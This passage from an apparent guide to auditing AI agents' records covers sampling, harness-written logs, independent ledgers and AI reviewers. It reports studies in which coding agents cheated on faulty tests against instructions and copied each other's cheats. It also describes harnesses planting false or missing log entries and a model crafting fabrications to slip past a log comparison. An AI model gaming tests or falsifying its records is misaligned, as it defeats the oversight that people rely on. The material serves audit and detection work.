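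Other records would be most useful for invented identities, remote examinations and planned tests, which account for 167 of the 618 findings. Several searches could report the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings describe about 265 distinct errors.

A diagnosis missing from a note is like an invoice that a company never entered in its books. Checking more notes would not help, because the chance of detecting the omission without the recording is close to zero. The clinic could ask the patient, but patients forget or misunderstand what a doctor told them.

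The clinic can avoid the problem by drawing the sample before it deletes any recordings. It could choose a few finished notes at random each day and, if the law and the patients allow it, keep the recordings until someone has checked the notes against them. Neither the clinician nor the scribe's vendor should know which consultations will be in the sample. Keeping recordings only when a patient complains would produce a useful file of problems, but not a random sample.

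### When bad records come in clusters

AI systems can repeat a mistake many times in one place and learn bad habits from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could report the fault or submit correct code that failed. Some cheated by writing code just to pass the test, although their instructions forbade it.

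In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. An auditor who examined only one part of a network, one round or one problem could therefore badly misjudge how common cheating was overall.

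The study gives strong evidence that cheating spreads when agents see it. In a smaller team experiment, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The study does not show how often clusters of cheating arise in ordinary use, because the first cheats in these networks were planted and all the tasks were programming problems.

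Clustering does not invalidate a simple random sample. Suppose an AI bookkeeper has written 200,000 entries in 1,000 sessions of 200 entries each. In 50 of the sessions every entry is wrong, and all the others are correct. A randomly drawn entry still has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, just as it would if the errors were scattered evenly. The result changes if the auditor saves time by taking entries in batches:

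| How the auditor draws the entries | Entries checked | Chance of including a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 at random from the whole list | 60 | 95% |
| 10 from each of six random sessions | 60 | 27% |
| 60 from one random session | 60 | 5% |
| All entries from three random sessions | 600 | 14% |

To reach 95 percent by checking whole sessions, the auditor would have to check 57 of them, or 11,400 entries, because every entry after the first in a session adds nothing new.

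Real clusters are seldom this extreme, and Kaur's correction for similar test prompts applies to them too. For m items from each batch with a correlation of ρ, it divides the sample size by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten entries per session and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 60 entries carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. The effect was smaller in Fox and colleagues' notes, although several notes described each consultation. Allowing for it widened the 95 percent interval for the failure rate only from 27.6–35.3 percent to 27.0–35.6 percent, equivalent to having about 450 independent notes instead of 565. For the same reason, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, counted each synthetic company as one unit of evidence, even when an AI agent had audited its books three times.

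Clusters also make a single bad item more informative. If one sampled entry is wrong, the auditor should check the rest of that session and the work of any agents that shared files with it. These extra items help the auditor find the extent of the damage, but they should not count toward the estimate of the overall error rate, because the auditor did not choose them at random.

### Separate samples for each model version

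Suppose the company switches its AI bookkeeper to a new model in October, and the new model writes 50,000 of the year's 200,000 entries. A random sample of 60 would include about 15 of them. If all 15 are correct, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that the new model's error rate is below about 18 percent. To show with the same confidence that each model's error rate is below 5 percent, the auditor needs a random sample of 59 entries from each model, all of them correct.

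Models can differ greatly, even when they come from the same company. After seeing one accepted cheat, 96 percent of Vaid's agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated, compared with 58 percent of those running gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But an earlier study, which Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two studies used different set-ups, so the new version may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, a good result for one of a developer's models is poor evidence about its other models.

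A change of instructions can matter as much as a change of model. In Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, and with no teammates' work to copy, 4 of 68 cheated. Spending limits also matter. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8 percent of Mercor's accounting criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 56.4 percent with $50. The auditor should therefore ask for the dates of all such changes and treat the records before and after a major one as separate populations.

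The company may not know when its model changed. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes, so they could only date the notes. A buyer can ask the vendor to put the version on every record. Otherwise, the auditor can sample each month separately and look for sudden changes, although a small monthly sample will reveal only large ones.

When a new version arrives, the auditor can use the old result to guess how many deviations to expect and so plan the next sample. The old result cannot count towards the new version's 59 clean entries, even if the vendor describes the update as minor.

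## Auditing the log that an AI agent keeps of its own work

When an AI agent pays a company's suppliers, the model decides what to pay, but another program, the *harness*, usually writes the log. The harness passes messages between the model and its tools, such as the payment system. Whoever runs the harness is therefore the record-keeper, even if people call the record "the agent's log".

An auditor who draws 60 entries from this log and checks them against receipts and messages in the same log is comparing records from a single source. This can expose contradictions, but not a payment that the harness never recorded or an invented payment with matching receipts and messages.

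### Sixteen frameworks with one writer each

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent, and found none. The closest were logs in three frameworks to which the software only adds entries. One of these logs also has a checksum, but the software calculates it itself.

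An AI model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line behind each one. A model from a second company reached the same judgement on 15 of the 16 and also found no such record. People rechecked some of the study's other judgements about the frameworks, but not these. The search left out products whose source code is not public, such as Claude Code.

A *hash chain* would be easy to add to any framework. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so later changes become visible. Dai and colleagues added one to the harness aider and then made aider write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the chain's check, because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

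Harnesses also lose log entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, calls were missing from the log for this or a similar reason. Of the 365 unaltered logs that the researchers compared with an outside record, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. An auditor should therefore treat the logs of different harnesses as separate populations.

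### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested how much a careful reader can learn from a log. They had five harnesses run fourteen programming tasks and gave the logs to AI models from three companies. The models named the fault the agent had been working on in 91, 81 and 74 percent of runs. When they saw only the finished code, none named it in more than 17 percent of runs. A log is therefore very useful for working out what went wrong, provided it is true.

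The models were much worse at judging whether the agent's log was true. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and mark which of those passages rested on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then checked who had written each passage. Claude Sonnet 5 overstated the share of supported passages by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek V4 Pro by 46 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 55. Between 4 and 15 percent of the quoted passages did not appear in the material.

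The researchers also altered one item in each of 115 logs, by removing something, changing it or inventing it. They gave the original and the altered copy to separate readers and asked whether anyone had tampered with the log:

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

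Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall, since Gemini caught more alterations only by flagging two in five honest logs. If 5 percent of an agent's logs were false, a random sample of 60 would contain about three false ones. Sonnet would flag one or two of those and about three of the 57 honest logs. Most of the four or five logs it flagged would therefore be honest, and the auditor would have no evidence outside the logs to show which were false.

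Missing replies were the hardest to notice. When the researchers asked whether aider's logs were faithful, Sonnet flagged as doubtful 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful logs. Newer models may read more carefully, but a well-made omission leaves no contradiction for any reader to find.

### Comparing the log with a second one

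Dai and colleagues also ran the agents in a test environment that kept its own ledger, outside the harness's control. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so the ledger recorded every message to and from the model, every program started and every file changed. Software then compared the ledger with the log to find omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and inventions or rewrites, which appear only in the log.

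In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before 84 runs with GPT-5.5 and then altered 66 of the resulting logs. The comparison detected 64 of the 66 alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, all 19 inventions and 16 of 17 rewrites. In the 84 original logs, it reported no inventions or rewrites, but it reported omissions in 15, which were real gaps left by SWE-agent.

These samples are small, so the true error rates are uncertain. At 95 percent confidence, the false-alarm rate is below about 3.5 percent (none in 84 logs) and the miss rate is below about 9 percent (two in 66), for alterations of this kind. An earlier test on five log formats found 109 of 115 alterations, but flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers added exceptions for harmless text. A company that applies the method to a new log format should expect false alarms at first.

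The researchers then gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded, because the software only checked whether the sentence had occurred at all. After the researchers let each ledger item match only one log item, the next 50 attempts failed.

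A harness can also pass the model false information. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing result from a software test to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The ledger's copy of the messages therefore contained the same false result, but the ledger also recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

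All of this depends on the ledger being genuine, and someone who controls both the harness and the ledger can falsify both. The company that supplies the model may hold a third copy. The researchers retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly, but they checked only one supplier. Their tasks were all programming tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so the error rates may not hold for agents that work for days or handle money.

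The comparison between the log and the ledger has to be mechanical. When the researchers simply gave the AI readers the ledger along with the log, the readers named the fault about as often as with the log alone. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, and a ledger entry proves that the agent produced those words but not that they were true.

### Two histories with the same log

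Zhao (2026) states in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that records can settle a claim about an agent only if the claim specifies the actions and period it covers, the policy and its version, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

The main example is an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". To make this claim checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before each email was sent, a signed-in person must have approved a *grant*, a permission that names the recipient and identifies the exact attachment. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every delivery.

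There are three possible verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that one email broke the policy. It is *supported* if they show that no email is missing and that every one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. Before the auditor has any March records, for example, the agent's settings may show an approval step, but they do not show which emails it sent. These are the four emails in the example:

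| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three records agree, and the approval came before the email | Complied |
| Second | The agent's log shows a click in its own chat window, but a complete grant log has no grant | Broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| Third | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth | The gateway recorded it, but the agent's signed log did not | Undecidable, because a person may have used the agent's account |

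The agent's own software recorded the click in the second row, so the click does not count. Zhao cites a draft internet standard that makes the same distinction and states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

The central argument is a short lemma. Suppose the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, each with a grant, and logged both. In a second possible history, it also sent *c* without a grant and didn't log it. The two logs are identical, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must answer "undecidable".

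So if the agent could always have committed one more violation without changing anyone else's records, the claim can never be supported. Signing the log does not help, because the signature on a log without *c* is valid in both histories.

Zhao assumes that the agent and its operators may leave actions out but never record actions that did not happen. Auditors can't rely on this assumption, since a harness can invent entries as easily as omit them. The email example is only an illustration, and nobody has yet tested the method on real claims.

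### Where sampling fits in

The argument also applies to sampling, though Zhao does not discuss it and the lemma covers only rules that never make a mistake. A sampling plan accepts a small risk of a mistake, but because the two logs are identical, a random sample has the same chance of passing in both histories. If the auditor limits the chance of passing the dishonest history to 5 percent, the honest one also passes at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the sample size.

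The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the gateway's record. Suppose it lists 2,000 emails in March and the auditor looks up the grants for 59 of them. One email without a grant contradicts the claim that a person approves every email, provided that the agent sent it and the grant log is complete. If all 59 have valid grants, the auditor can conclude only that fewer than 5 percent of the emails lacked one, at 95 percent confidence. A claim that an auditor will test by sampling should include a tolerable rate of exceptions and a confidence level from the start.

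Zhao would not call the third email a violation, because the grant may have existed in the lost log. Under auditing standards, an auditor would ordinarily count it as a deviation, like a missing invoice. The auditor can include it in the calculation and report it as unresolved. One such email in a sample of 60 raises the upper limit from 4.87 to 7.7 percent. The claim that fewer than 5 percent lacked a grant is then undecidable, but the records have not contradicted it.

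If both records share an identifier, software can compare all 2,000 emails, so the auditor does not need to sample for missing grants. Sampling is still useful for anything a person has to read or ask about.

### A plan for 40,000 payments

Suppose an agent made 40,000 payments to suppliers, totaling €60 million, in one quarter. The company claims that fewer than 5 percent of the payments lacked a valid invoice and approval, and that it paid less than €1.8 million it did not owe.

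The auditor first copies the agent's log to a place that neither the agent nor its operators can change. The auditor then obtains a list of payments directly from the bank, covering every account in the company's name so that payments from a forgotten account are included. If the bank debits payments in batches, the auditor asks for the individual payments in each batch. None of this correspondence should pass through mailboxes or folders that the agent can read.

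#### Matching every line

Software compares the totals and then matches every payment by date, amount, destination account and reference. This might be the result:

| | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in the bank's file | 40,000 | €60,000,000 |
| Entries in the agent's log | 39,991 | €59,988,600 |
| Bank payments without a log entry | 15 | €21,300 |
| Log entries without a bank payment | 6 | €9,900 |

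The totals differ by only €11,400, but the unmatched lines add up to €31,200, because omissions and inventions partly cancel out. If the six unmatched log entries had been worth €21,300, the totals would have agreed.

The auditor investigates all 21. The agent may have sent a payment twice after a connection failed and logged it only once. The bank may have rejected a payment, or made it after the quarter ended. The software matches each log entry to at most one payment, because otherwise it would accept the duplicate, as the first version of Dai and colleagues' comparison accepted copied sentences.

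This step covers every payment, so it has no sampling risk. However, a perfect match would be no evidence about the log if someone had rebuilt the log from the bank's file. At Wirecard, the books matched the trustee's confirmations because the bookkeepers had copied the figures from those confirmations. The company can rule out such rebuilding by depositing a fingerprint of the log with an outsider every day, before the bank produces its file for that day.

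#### Sixty payments from the bank to the log

The bank's file shows where the money went but not why, so the auditor draws 60 payments at random from the file and opens the full log entry for each. The entry should identify the invoice and the approval. The auditor looks up the approval on the authorisation server, because the agent's note that a manager agreed is no better evidence than the click in the chat window was.

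If all 60 sampled payments pass, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 4.87 percent of payments lack an invoice on file or a recorded approval. This limit assumes that the server's records are accurate. The check does not test whether the invoices are genuine.

#### Sixty entries from the log to the bank

Next, the auditor draws 60 entries from the log and checks them against the bank's records. The auditor should draw from all entries about money, including those that the matching of payments left out, such as cancelled payments and refunds. If the log shows a refund of €2,000 from a supplier, the bank's records should show that the money arrived. For payments, the auditor compares the supplier's name in the log with the account holder's name at the bank.

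Both samples also test the software's matching. If it had paired two €900 payments with the wrong entries, a person comparing the names would probably notice.

#### A sample of the money

Neither the bank's records nor the log can show whether the company owed the money. To test this, the auditor draws a monetary-unit sample of payments from the bank's file. The tolerable amount is 3 percent of the total, as in the earlier example of €50 million in receivables, so the sample again has 100 items. For each selected payment, the auditor asks the supplier, at an independently checked address, for its own copy of the invoice. The auditor also looks for evidence of delivery, such as the carrier's record or the goods themselves.

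Whether a delivery record is independent depends on whom the auditor suspects. A receipt signed by a warehouse worker is independent of the agent if the agent cannot write to the warehouse's system, but not of the company's managers, who could order the worker to sign.

If all 100 payments were owed in full, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that less than €1.8 million was wrongly paid. As in the receivables example, a single overpayment would make the sample fail, so an auditor who expects €300,000 of wrong payments should draw 137 items rather than 100.

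This sample still cannot find invoices that the agent failed to pay. For those, the auditor has to start from the suppliers' statements.

### 6,000 clean documents from the agent's own store

Checking the 120 sampled entries at ten minutes each would take 20 hours, and tracing 100 payments to suppliers at an hour and a half each would take 150 hours. Suppose the company offers an easier check instead. The agent has stored an invoice, an approval note and a receipt for each payment, and a reviewer has compared 6,000 randomly chosen sets of these documents with the log and found no contradictions.

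The rule of three then puts the rate of contradictions below 3/6,000, or 0.05 percent, so at most about 20 of the 40,000 payments have papers that disagree with the log. The limit from a sample of 60 is nearly a hundred times higher.

The two limits measure different things, however. If the agent paid a supplier that does not exist, and the invoice, approval note and receipt all came from the agent, the papers will agree perfectly. The 6,000 documents put no limit on the rate of such payments. As with forged paper, reading more of them hardly lowers the chance that the whole store is unreliable. The two methods would deal with five possible problems as follows:

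| Problem | 6,000 documents from the agent's store | The plan above |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread an invoice and paid the wrong amount | Likely to find it if it is common | Likely to find it if it is common |
| The agent paid twice and logged one payment | Cannot find it | Finds every case by matching lines |
| The agent logged a payment it never made | Cannot find it if the papers agree | Finds every case by matching lines |
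| The agent invented a manager's approval | Cannot find it if the note looks right | Likely to find it if 5% of payments are affected |
| The agent paid an invented supplier | Cannot find it if the papers agree | Likely to find it if 3% of the money is affected |

The plan can still miss a few payments to an invented supplier, or a real supplier who helps with the fraud. If the main worry is careless copying, the 6,000 documents are worth checking, because doing so would reveal errors far too rare for a sample of 60 to catch.

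### When nobody else kept a record

Payments are easy to check because a bank always keeps its own record. If an agent spent the quarter sorting documents or writing internal reports, there may be no outside record. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, rank the evidence about AI agents that trade shares. They put confirmation from an exchange or broker first and the agent's own explanation last, with its internal logs, repeating the work and inspecting the model in between. They argue that a firm should never sign off any stage of the work on the agent's account alone.

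The auditor can first look for outside records that nobody thought of as evidence:

- The company that supplies the model may have stored copies of the agent's calls. Its bill can also help, since a log that accounts for only half of the usage on the bill is probably incomplete.
- Other systems may have recorded the agent's effects, as when a website logged its visits or a colleague received its emails.
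- The final result may still exist. An auditor can run a finished program or recalculate a report without knowing how the agent produced it.

Repeating an agent's work is a better check on calculations than on judgements. Ren, Zhang and colleagues note that an agent may decide differently when given the same inputs, so a different answer the second time does not prove that the log is false.

If none of this works, the auditor should give the verdict as "undecidable". The auditor can still report that the log is internally consistent, but should name the missing record and not use the sample to state a confidence level about what the agent did. The report should list a lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

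To fix the problem for the next audit, Zhao recommends that the company choose a second system to record each type of action that matters, such as a gateway that every outgoing email has to pass through, and routinely compare the two records. This can take little code and storage. Dai and colleagues' system is about 230 lines of standard parts, plus a short set of rules for each log format, and the ledger needs to be only slightly larger than the logs it checks. But a second log of everything an agent reads and writes may contain a lot of private information, so Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the verdict depends on and limiting who can see them and for how long.

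A second log written within the same company protects against a faulty agent, but not against managers who control both logs. To guard against those managers, someone outside the company has to hold the second log.

### What the EU's logging duty requires

The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page in its online guide to the Act. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help monitor it in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, including the time of each use and the people who verified the results.

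These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

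The payment agent would normally fall outside the duty. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes sorting job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits, but not paying suppliers. The company would keep its log for its own reasons, or because accounting law requires it.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 does not require anyone independent to write the log, test whether it is complete or compare it with another record, so a log written only by the harness could comply. The more detailed technical standards are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft European standard on logging, has sections on which events to log and on storing and protecting logs, but none devoted to checking logs against a second record. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that, under the related international draft, an organisation's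 own governance rules determine who can read, write or delete logs.

The Act also limits how soon companies may discard the logs. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for companies that supply the system. If a company keeps its logs for only six months, an auditor who starts work in January could find that those from the first half of the previous year have been deleted.

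## When an AI system examines every record

In the plan for the agent's 40,000 payments, software matched every line, and people read samples of the invoices and approvals. An AI system could read the invoices and approvals for all 40,000 payments, and some people conclude that auditors no longer need samples. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that assurance teams already use AI agents to test controls continuously on whole populations.

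### What reading everything changes

Examining every record eliminates sampling risk, which matters most when errors are rare. A sample of 60 would almost certainly miss a single ruinous invoice among 200,000, but an AI system that reads them all and recognises two-thirds of such invoices would probably find it. The system can also compare every invoice with every other one, while a small sample will rarely contain both copies of a duplicate.

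Examining every record does not change the nonsampling risk from forged documents or from invoices that the company never entered. For example, an AI system that read Parmalat's complete files in March 2003 would have found a signed letter confirming Bonlat's balance, but the letter was forged.

The system may also have read less than its operator thinks. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification software that checked a register of 3,413 public addresses. For 74 of them, the software returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its read limit, so the rest of the file may have been cut off. An AI system can miss the last pages of a long contract in the same way. The auditor should ask how many records the system opened, how many it read to the end, and which ones it skipped and why.

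### What audit regulators ask for

Until 2024, the PCAOB's standards did not specify what an auditor should do with items flagged by a test of every record. That year, the PCAOB amended AS 2301, its standard on responding to the risk of misstatement, to add rules on this. According to the SEC's notice of the amendments, auditors mainly use software that examines every record to find out where the risks are. Some also use it as the test itself, mostly on revenue, inventory, journal entries, expected credit losses and investments.

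Under the new rules, the auditor has to determine whether the flagged items are misstatements or reveal a weakness in the company's controls. The PCAOB does not prescribe how many to examine, and the auditor can sometimes deal with them in groups. For example, hundreds of differences between invoices and payments may all come from changes in the exchange rate. An auditor who selected only certain items for testing must also consider whether the rest could contain a material misstatement, and test them if there is a reasonable possibility that they do.

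Commenters asked the PCAOB whether testing a whole population provides enough evidence if the test flags nothing. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary too much. In its example, software uses the company's own information to compare the quantity on every invoice with the quantity shipped. The auditor may still need to examine a sample of documents that came from outside the company, such as purchase orders and cash receipts. A complete match between two sets of company records is weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason as KPMG's totals at Wirecard.

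The amendments deal with data analysis in general and leave AI to other projects. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the PCAOB stresses that people must continue to supervise the output of generative AI. They also describe a review of the six largest British firms by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator. None of the firms formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality, and only one had any indicators for this. Without such indicators, a firm cannot tell how many errors its tools miss.

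Other recent guidance covers who should do the checking. A British government toolkit for managing the risks of public-sector AI, published in September 2026, recommends tests by people "independent from the AI project team". The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) requires bodies that certify how organisations manage AI to be impartial. Neither addresses the possibility that the examiner and the system being examined run on the same model.

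### Misses and false alarms in ledgers

Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditCopilot*, tested language models on 5,000 simulated journal entries, 50 of which were anomalies. They compared the models with the rule-based tests that auditors commonly run on ledgers, and with Isolation Forest, a statistical method for finding unusual entries:

| Method | Anomalies found, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of flags that were correct |
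|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tests | 50 | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 78 | 33% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |

At this rate, the rule-based tests would raise about 38,000 false alarms in a ledger of 200,000 entries. One person spending ten minutes on each would need three years to clear them. Mistral 8B would raise about 480, which would take two weeks to clear, but it would miss one anomaly in 25.

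The results on a real ledger are harder to interpret because nobody knew which entries were wrong. Kadir and colleagues labelled them using the rule-based tests, so a model scored well if it agreed with the rules, and a fraud that broke no rule counted as a normal entry. The most accurate model, Gemma-7B, found 256 of the 329 entries the rules had flagged, with 32 false alarms. When the researchers removed Isolation Forest's result from Gemma-7B's instructions, the false alarms rose to 1,973. Most of these models are small and newer ones may do better, but an auditor who changes a model's instructions can't rely on an error rate measured before the change.

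The results also depend on which model does the reviewing. In the scribe census, Fox and colleagues gave two reviewing models the same strict instruction and the same candidate errors from 115 medical notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 confirmed at least one failure in 54.8 percent of the notes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 27.8 percent.

### Missing facts are the hardest to find

The same research group tested how well AI reviewers notice omissions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They took medical notes they had checked against transcripts and made a flawed copy of each, with one fact removed, added or altered. An AI reviewer with access to the transcript then scored both versions. A reviewer that guessed would give the flawed copy the lower score half the time.

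Across eight designs, the reviewers scored the flawed copy lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when a fact had been removed. New wording, repeated votes and automatic tuning of the instructions changed how many notes the reviewers flagged, but did not make them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

Reversing the direction of the test did help. The reviewer first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, as an auditor starts from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales. One version checked each fact separately. It detected 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A cheaper version did everything in a single request, detecting 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagging 6.2 percent of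 the complete ones. Both versions usually missed the omission if the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else.

Suppose that 150 of 1,000 notes lack a fact they should contain, which is close to the share in the census. The second version would flag about 55 of them, along with 53 complete notes. Of the 892 notes it cleared, 95 would still lack a fact, an omission rate of 10.6 percent, compared with 15 percent before the AI system read every note. The rate for a given scribe could be quite different, because Fox and colleagues had to recalibrate their methods for notes from commercial products.

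### 6.2 percent or 24.4 percent

People also miss errors. In their census, Fox and colleagues cite a finding that unaided clinicians detected errors in 6.2 percent of AI-written notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer detected them in 24.4 percent of the same notes.

The figures come from *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, a preprint that Bergman, Liu and colleagues posted on 21 August 2026. It compares one company's scribe with clinicians on 385 simulated consultations in five countries. All the authors are affiliated with that company, so they have an interest in a low error rate, although they published both the low and high figures as a range. Fox and colleagues, who build evaluation tools commercially, have an interest in showing that clinicians overlook errors, because such evidence helps to sell those tools. They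 state that their study used none of their commercial products.

The clinicians could have found anywhere from about a quarter of the flawed notes to all of them, so the gap between the two figures does not show how many they missed. They found about a quarter if every note the automated reviewer flagged contained an error, but if they found them all, about three quarters of the automated flags were false. To find out, someone would have to re-examine the notes on which the clinicians and the automated reviewer disagreed.

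Having people check the errors an AI reviewer flags might not settle whether those errors are genuine. In another preprint by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians made that judgment about flagged errors, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Before people can check an AI reviewer, they need a definition of an error narrow enough for two of them to apply the same way.

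### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A company might respond to these miss rates by adding a second AI reviewer, or ten. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 percent. But models trained on similar data tend to miss the same things. If p is the miss rate and ρ the correlation between the reviewers' misses, the chance that both miss an error is:

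p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

At ρ = 0.5 this is 5.5 percent, so the second reviewer catches less than half of what the first one missed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander extend the argument to n similar reviewers. If every pair has the same correlation, the group is worth this number of independent reviewers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kaur's correction for similar test prompts has the same form. At ρ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2n / (n + 1), so any number of reviewers is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5, ten to 1.8 and a hundred to 1.98.

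This limit applies to the reviewers' average verdict, not to how often they all miss the same error, which depends on why their misses are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example with a 10 percent miss rate and a correlation of 0.44. Nine reviewers could all miss 4.6 percent of the errors if some errors are invisible to every reviewer, or 0.9 percent if errors merely vary in difficulty. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases by testing two reviewers and has to run at least three on the same records to do so.

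Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how much different kinds of reviewer would catch. Most of the numbers behind these estimates are assumptions:

| Figure | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Independent votes from nine AI judges of seven model families | About 2 | Measured in an earlier study of judges that scored AI output |
| Correlation between those judges | 0.44 | Calculated from the nine judges |
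| Share of misses with a common cause, same model and tools | 90% | Assumed |
| The same, different version of the model | 70% | Assumed |
| The same, different vendor | 46% | Calculated from the nine judges, as the highest value that fits |
| The same, several vendors plus a fixed rule-based check | 5% | Assumed, from a standard for safety electronics |
| Chance that an internal team reports an error it has caught | 60% | Assumed |
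| Miss rate of one reviewer | 10% | Assumed |

Ghanem and Al-Bander consider an internal audit team that checks an AI agent with a second agent of the same model family. In their model, the team would catch and report 5.9 percent of the errors that the first agent missed and that left a trace in its log. This is the assumed 60 percent multiplied by a catch rate of 9.9 percent, which follows from the assumed 90 percent. Other values they consider give results from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. They describe the calculation as a study of their model, not as evidence about any real agent.

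A company gains more from adding a different kind of reviewer than from adding another copy of the same one. A short program with fixed rules can check sums and match invoices to deliveries without sharing a language model's weaknesses. People also differ from AI reviewers. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors.

### Samples from the flagged and the cleared records

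To find out how well an AI examiner works on a particular set of records, people have to re-examine some of them. They usually check the flagged ones, since those need action anyway. This reveals false alarms but not misses, which are all among the cleared records.

Suppose an AI system reads 200,000 invoices, flags 6,000 and clears the rest. The auditor draws a random sample from each group, and people re-examine both samples:

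| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 6,000 | 194,000 | 200,000 |
| Re-examined by people | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Found to be bad | 120 | 3 | 123 |
| Estimated bad invoices in the group | 3,600 | 1,940 | 5,540 |

In the flagged sample, 60 percent of invoices were bad, compared with 1 percent in the cleared sample. Applying each rate to its whole group gives an estimated 5,540 bad invoices, or 2.8 percent of the population. Dividing the 123 bad invoices found by the 500 checked would give 24.6 percent, which is too high because people checked one in 30 of the flagged invoices but only one in 647 of the cleared ones.

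The system caught 3,600 of an estimated 5,540 bad invoices, so its detection probability is about 65 percent. It flagged 3 percent of all invoices, close to the true rate only because its 2,400 false alarms roughly offset its 1,940 misses.

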